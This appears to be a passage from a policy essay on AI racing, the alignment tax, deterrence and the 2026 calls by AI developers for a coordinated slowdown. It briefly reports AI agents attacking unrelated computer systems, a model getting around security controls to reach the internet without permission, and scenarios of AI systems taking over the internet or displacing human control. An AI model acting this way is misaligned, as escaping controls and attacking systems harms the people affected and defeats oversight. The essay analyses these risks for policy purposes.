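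Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace, because no state will try to dominate the others if it expects them to wreck its project first. They call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep disputes from escalating, they want states to make clear in advance what they would do at each stage, build large data centers far from cities, and open them to inspection.

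*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the scheme would require AI projects to have security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. States would also have to believe one another's threats, even though past sabotage has mostly occurred in wartime and destroying a data center would be a dramatic step. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such standoff temporary, but concedes that an unrestrained race also carries a risk of escalation.

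*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the research organization RAND, also examined the proposal. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that the RAND analysis called the proposal's threats "unilateral and coercive", and replies that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. The disagreement is a bad sign for the proposal, because if American experts cannot agree on whether wrecking a data center is self-defense, the country that owned the data center is unlikely to see it that way.

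Free alignment changes the calculation on both sides. Suppose a state would gain 10 by dominating its rival and lose 10 in a disaster, and expects the attempt to provoke attacks that cost it 5. If its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, the attempt is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − 5 = −1,

so the state holds back. With free alignment the attempt is worth 5, and the state goes ahead.

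Suppose the rival would lose 6 under foreign domination and 10 in a disaster. With free alignment, it expects to lose 6 instead of 7.2 if it lets the project finish, so it has slightly less reason to attack. But without free alignment there would have been no project to attack, so in this example the fear of losing control of AI was helping to keep the peace.

Racing directly causes this harm. A state attacks because it expects to be at its rival's mercy soon. Two states that advance together at an agreed pace have less to fear from each other, though an agreement could still lead to conflict if one side accused the other of cheating.

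Fear of attack also depends on how much people think the winner will gain. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* identifies the belief that superintelligence leads to world domination as a main point in the argument for deterrence. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making countries better able to withstand a rival's AI, so that coming second is less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience and mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. These remedies would work at any alignment tax, because they reduce what a country loses by coming second.

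### Technology that works as intended

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduces *structural risk*, the danger that a technology creates by changing the situation in which people make decisions. Its example is the use of railways before the First World War. European armies planned to move their troops by rail on interlocking timetables, so once a crisis began, leaders had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped start the war, although the trains worked and nobody misused them.

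Their main example for AI is nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons feels safe if it could still strike back after a surprise attack, often from hidden submarines. AI might help a rival find them. Suppose a country has ten submarines and its rival has a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The rival then has a 35 percent chance of finding all ten. If its chance of finding each one rises to 99 percent, its chance of finding all ten rises to 90 percent. The country might now fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, even if it never wanted a war and the AI did exactly what its owners asked.

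Nuclear rivalry is much older than the AI race, and submarines would become easier to find even without the race. Racing increases the risk by giving countries less time to respond. A country that sees the change coming over ten years can build decoys or negotiate limits, but it may manage neither if the change takes one year.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider how competition affects the design of AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, it had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that braking too readily would make it look worse than competitors' cars. A brake with no false alarms would have removed that reason. Free alignment should prevent many accidents of this kind, but it would not reduce the danger in the submarine example.

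Systems that act too fast for anyone to correct them fall between these two cases. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each has promised to annihilate the other if attacked. A system then malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version a machine launches the response, and in another a person does so on the machine's advice, with the same result. Better detectors would make such a war less likely, but the deeper cause is the promise to retaliate, which leaves no room for mistakes.

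### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose control of their future without a war or a coup. In Critch's main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for people to follow, until they form a self-sufficient "production web". In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones have to relax their rules or fall behind. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

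Critch varies the roles in his scenario to show that the outcome hardly depends on who does what. Managers lose their jobs first in one version, and engineers do in another. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon rejoins them. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI or company might change little while the pressure to compete remains.

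The story is a flawed example of free alignment, however, because the companies' software pursues goals that nobody fully understands, and even their worried directors can't tell whether it still serves people. If the systems were perfectly aligned, the directors could ask what was happening and order them to stop before the drinking water ran out.

Kulveit and colleagues rely less on such failures. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies and governments therefore have to take ordinary people into account, because they do the work, buy the products and pay the taxes. If AI does the work, companies and governments have less reason to do so, even if every system obeys its owner. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning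 individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

The strength of this argument depends on how much keeping people in charge slows growth. Suppose most owners of AI companies reinvest 99 percent of their profits, while a more humane group reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people's welfare. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the humane group's share of it has fallen by only about 31 percent. If the group instead reinvests as much as everyone else but requires people to approve its decisions, and this halves its growth rate, its share falls by 99 percent. Waiting for human approval could therefore shrink the group's share far more than spending on welfare would, even with a zero alignment tax.

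*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption may not hold, because if automation badly damaged the economy or caused political upheaval, there might be less money for the next generation of AI.

Most of this harm would occur even if developers agreed to stop racing, because it comes from competition among the companies and governments that use AI. That competition would continue even if a single developer supplied them all. A slower race between developers would only delay the harm. Alignment without a tax could bring it sooner, because managers now hesitate to give authority to systems that make things up or ignore instructions, and they would hesitate less if the systems always did as they were told.

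### Too little time to adapt

Racing most directly reduces the time everyone else has to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case where AI takes over AI research and makes it ten times as fast, so that a decade of progress fits into one year. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law could respond five times in a decade, but couldn't finish responding once in that year. Courts, schools and unions would have the same difficulty, as would regulators dealing with the sudden automation of whole industries.

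A fast race also leaves less time to agree on limits. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible if progress is gradual. If the most dangerous systems arrive within months of the first clear warning, governments may not react in time.

Alignment that takes no extra work removes a delay that would have given institutions some time to prepare. Suppose developers would otherwise have spent two years aligning a system before releasing it. Without that work, they would release it two years earlier. The public would be safer from misaligned AI but would have less time to prepare for obedient AI.

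Racing may not benefit even the winner. RAND argues that countries and companies that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they cope better with the disruption it causes. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to spend more on preparing for that disruption and less on speed.

### The case for racing anyway

There is a strong case that racing would be acceptable if alignment were free. Free alignment would rule out an AI that nobody can control, which is the disaster that threatens every side at once. In Armstrong's race model, the risk would be zero, however hostile the rivals were. In Tan's model, no state would deploy an AI at an expected loss because it feared that its rival would deploy first. The remaining harms mostly require somebody to choose them or make a mistake, and people have some experience in preventing both. For example, the world has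 so far avoided nuclear war.

Aligned systems could also help with the remaining dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects them to advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's data center and report only whether it complied with an agreement. Such an inspector would be possible if there were no alignment tax, but both sides would still need to be convinced that it was aligned with their agreement and not with whoever built it.

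AI can help defend against attacks only if the defenses are ready in time. A system that can design vaccines may take months to protect anyone, because factories have to make the vaccine and people have to receive it. Racing hastens the development of AI capable of attacks as well as defensive AI.

Competition can also spread power. If five developers have equally capable and obedient systems, none of them can easily dominate the rest, whereas a single worldwide project would have nobody to restrain it. This is a good argument against a monopoly, but more owners mean more chances for misuse. If each of ten developers had a 1 percent chance per year of letting its AI help with a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10 percent a year. Several developers could also exist without racing if they all kept to a common pace.

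Bostrom makes the most ambitious case for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, which is some 62 million a year, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligent medicine would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching the technology kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

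(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Another of Bostrom's models allows for delay, during which safety improves but people keep dying. With no alignment tax, the remaining risk would come from causes such as war and misuse, and it would fall as the world prepared for them. The table uses his formula to calculate the delay that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today.

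| Risk of extinction if launched now | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If alignment with no alignment tax reduced the total risk to a few percent, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to launch immediately or almost immediately. Each year of delay would result in tens of millions of deaths and make the launch only slightly safer.

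The model counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to that would wait longer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he did not claim this was the right point of view, only that it might be part of one. His paper recommends no particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65. That objection would be much weaker if there were no alignment tax.

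Even if Bostrom is right about speed, that doesn't mean a race is the way to achieve it. The table gives the best delay for everyone together. Developers acting jointly could choose that delay, even if it was zero, but racing developers would go as fast as they could whether the best delay was zero or nine years, because each would be trying to win the prize.

Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology is ready and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. A developer with a clear lead could use some of that lead to pause. But he notes that nobody is sure who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

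## Slowing down alone and slowing down together

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that AI was advancing too fast, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training. They wanted more time to make their systems safe. Each company could slow down for a few weeks without anyone's permission, but they mostly asked for a slowdown that their rivals would join.

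### The calls and the delays

In July, senior staff at several developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for government support for a global slowdown of automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

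In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that groups of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He estimated that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not study such behavior in them. Current models do show it, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so, not that companies stop training.

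Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed the same day. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman also promised outside evaluators access to OpenAI, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". As Berkowitz quotes them, neither Altman's reply nor Musk's set a speed or a date.

Later that month OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

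On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. No incident had prompted the delay; the company wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a further experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable.

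### What each proposal asks of rivals

Altman and Greg Brockman replied within hours. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that supplied many of Gan's inputs, has a more direct plan. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with almost no preparation.

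| Proposal | Asked of rivals | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei, September) | Give an outside team such as METR the access an employee has | Require it of every leading developer |
| Coordination among democracies (Amodei, September) | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Make such talks legal, or mediate them |
| Coordination with China (Amodei, September) | Chinese developers also accept limits | Negotiate, check compliance and keep export controls on chips |
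| New law (Amodei, November) | Obey speed limits, and hold back models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Pass and enforce it |
| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI, November) | Accept the same limits and safety standards | Help set shared standards |
| Temporary pause (AI Futures Project) | Stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones | Order it |

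Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and its two delays required nothing of rivals. Everything else in the table depends on other companies or on a government. The measures a company took alone also gain much less time than the year or two Amodei wants.

### What a delay costs

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that six weeks is "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model of three developers gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. If one of three level developers falls six weeks behind, receiving its rewards later reduces its expected earnings by about 0.3 percent. Its chance of winning the prize also falls from 33 to 31 percent, which reduces its expected earnings by another 3.4 percent. If all three waited six weeks, each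 would lose only the 0.3 percent.

Apart from the time spent guarding against theft, the six weeks are an alignment tax of the kind Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. But in this example, about nine tenths of the damage to the developer comes from losing position to competitors. A method that halved the delay would halve the total damage, while a rule that applied to all developers would remove about nine tenths of it without making alignment any faster.

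The same model may explain why developers offer to delay by only weeks on their own but ask for years if everyone slows down together. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a developer who believes its own AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well, and a rival's only 60 percent. This developer worries that waiting makes a rival more likely to win. The table shows how safe its own system would have to become for a delay to be worth that risk, if the first system to finish decides the outcome.

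| Delay taken alone | Chance of finishing first | Chance of a good outcome its own system needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 80% |
| 6 weeks | 31% | 81.5% |
| 3 months | 29% | 83% |
| 6 months | 24% | 88% |
| 1 year | 17% | 99.5% |

Six weeks of safety work is worthwhile if it removes even a small part of the risk. A year of work has to remove almost all of it, and after two years even a perfectly safe system would not make up for the lost chance of winning. If the three developers waited together, any improvement would justify the delay, as far as safety is concerned. The same is true for a developer that waits alone if it considers its rivals as careful as itself, so mistrust, rather than the size of the tax, rules out a long delay here. The calculation assumes that rivals don't slow down in response, though in Gan's results they slow down somewhat.

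The 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes their work 20 percent faster, the wait sets them back by about two days. If it makes them twice as fast, they lose a week, and if ten times as fast, almost 13 days. Anthropic therefore loses little time by keeping this promise while each model is a modest improvement on the last. It will be most tempted to break the promise after a sudden jump in capability, when the wait matters most for safety.

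Berkowitz found it hard to imagine companies holding back with so much money at stake, especially if they were unsure that competitors would do the same. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record, eleven days before it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors plainly did not panic. Because Anthropic had already sold its shares, it did not face the harder test of announcing a delay just before an offering.

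### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can also make its promise of restraint conditional. For example, OpenAI promises in its Charter to help a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, though OpenAI judges which rivals qualify. In September, Altman answered Anthropic's call by agreeing to slow down and give evaluators access, a much smaller commitment than joining a rival's project.

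Other conditions let a company loosen its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It has to announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed for a similar step. The reasoning is that one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm if the same dangerous help is available from another company. But if every developer promises only to be a little safer than the least careful one, a single reckless company can lower the standard for all of them.

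A conditional promise can also encourage developers to be careful. In the two-developer game used earlier, suppose the alignment tax is 0.25. Against a careful rival, a developer then expects 5.25 if it is careless and 5 if it is careful. Now suppose the rival promises to be careful for exactly as long as the developer is, and would notice any change at once. If the developer is careless, both will be, and it expects only 3.5, so it does better to be careful. A promise to match can therefore achieve what would otherwise take a smaller tax, provided that each side can see what the other is doing. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for this reason.

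Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says of Anthropic's work, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody outside the company can check whether this condition has been met, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe. It would be easier to hold them to a stated threshold, such as a failed test that would end a training run.

### China

Earlier in 2026, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He still rejects a full stop because he thinks such countries must not build powerful AI first, but he now sees more room to slow down. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so he thinks American developers could slow down together for several months and still be ahead.

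But they could not take a year or two unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. This is why Amodei supports both talks with China and tight controls on chip exports. He praises the White House for arranging a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow time for reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back.

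### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to develop AI more slowly risk breaking antitrust law, because their agreement looks a lot like one to limit competition. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the public replies to the essay are part of an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to Huamani, they object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

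If the plaintiffs are right about the law, each developer may hold back on its own and may lobby for a common rule, but developers may not arrange one privately. In Gan's model, holding back alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

The companies also wanted broader protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A "moat" is a barrier that keeps new competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more safety regulation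 and the freedom to set limits among themselves. The two requests are compatible, since a company might accept either. But the companies would write the terms of a private agreement, which is a good reason for a regulator to prefer regulation.

Outside experts mostly opposed an exemption too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel, but that guidance would help. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One contributor doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case that an engineers' association lost after arguing that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Another noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards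 that suppress competition.

Evan Miller, a lawyer, is more hopeful, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They probably have the most room to share tests and standards, and the least to agree on speed. But shared standards, like audits, don't reduce the reward for arriving first. Cooperation that would remove this reward is also the most likely to be challenged in court, unless a government orders it.

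### The charge that slowing suits the leader

A leading company can gain from a collective slowdown because its rivals then find it harder to catch up. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop openly available AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

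Anthropic's conduct gives the critics some support. A month after calling for a slowdown, the company was showing congressional offices a draft bill that did not require everything it had called for. The bill leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

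Two rivals, Altman and Musk, endorsed this plan, although a company that is behind should dislike a plan that keeps it there. Their agreement is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, because both may have had business reasons for it. OpenAI had already paused its own training in August, and a developer that has to stop anyway benefits if the others stop too. Musk's company rents data center capacity to Anthropic.

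The six-week delay is stronger evidence, because a company that wanted only to preserve its lead would not give part of it away. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause might be a natural gap between training runs, with the computers doing other work. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing Anthropic's plans for November with what its computers did instead. Amodei's proposals for legislation also fit poorly with a desire for legal protection, since he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the new law.

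Whether a slowdown favors the leader depends a good deal on what it limits. Suppose one developer is six months ahead. If a rule limits how fast everyone may advance, the others stay six months behind. If it limits how capable a model may be, the others reach the limit six months after the leader does, and the lead disappears until the limit rises. Amodei's September proposal to limit the rate of progress is therefore more open to the critics' charge than a fixed limit on capability would be. His November proposal, to hold back models that pass certain thresholds without better safety, falls in between. The leader would have to stop at each threshold, but if it also had the best safety research, it could be the first to continue.
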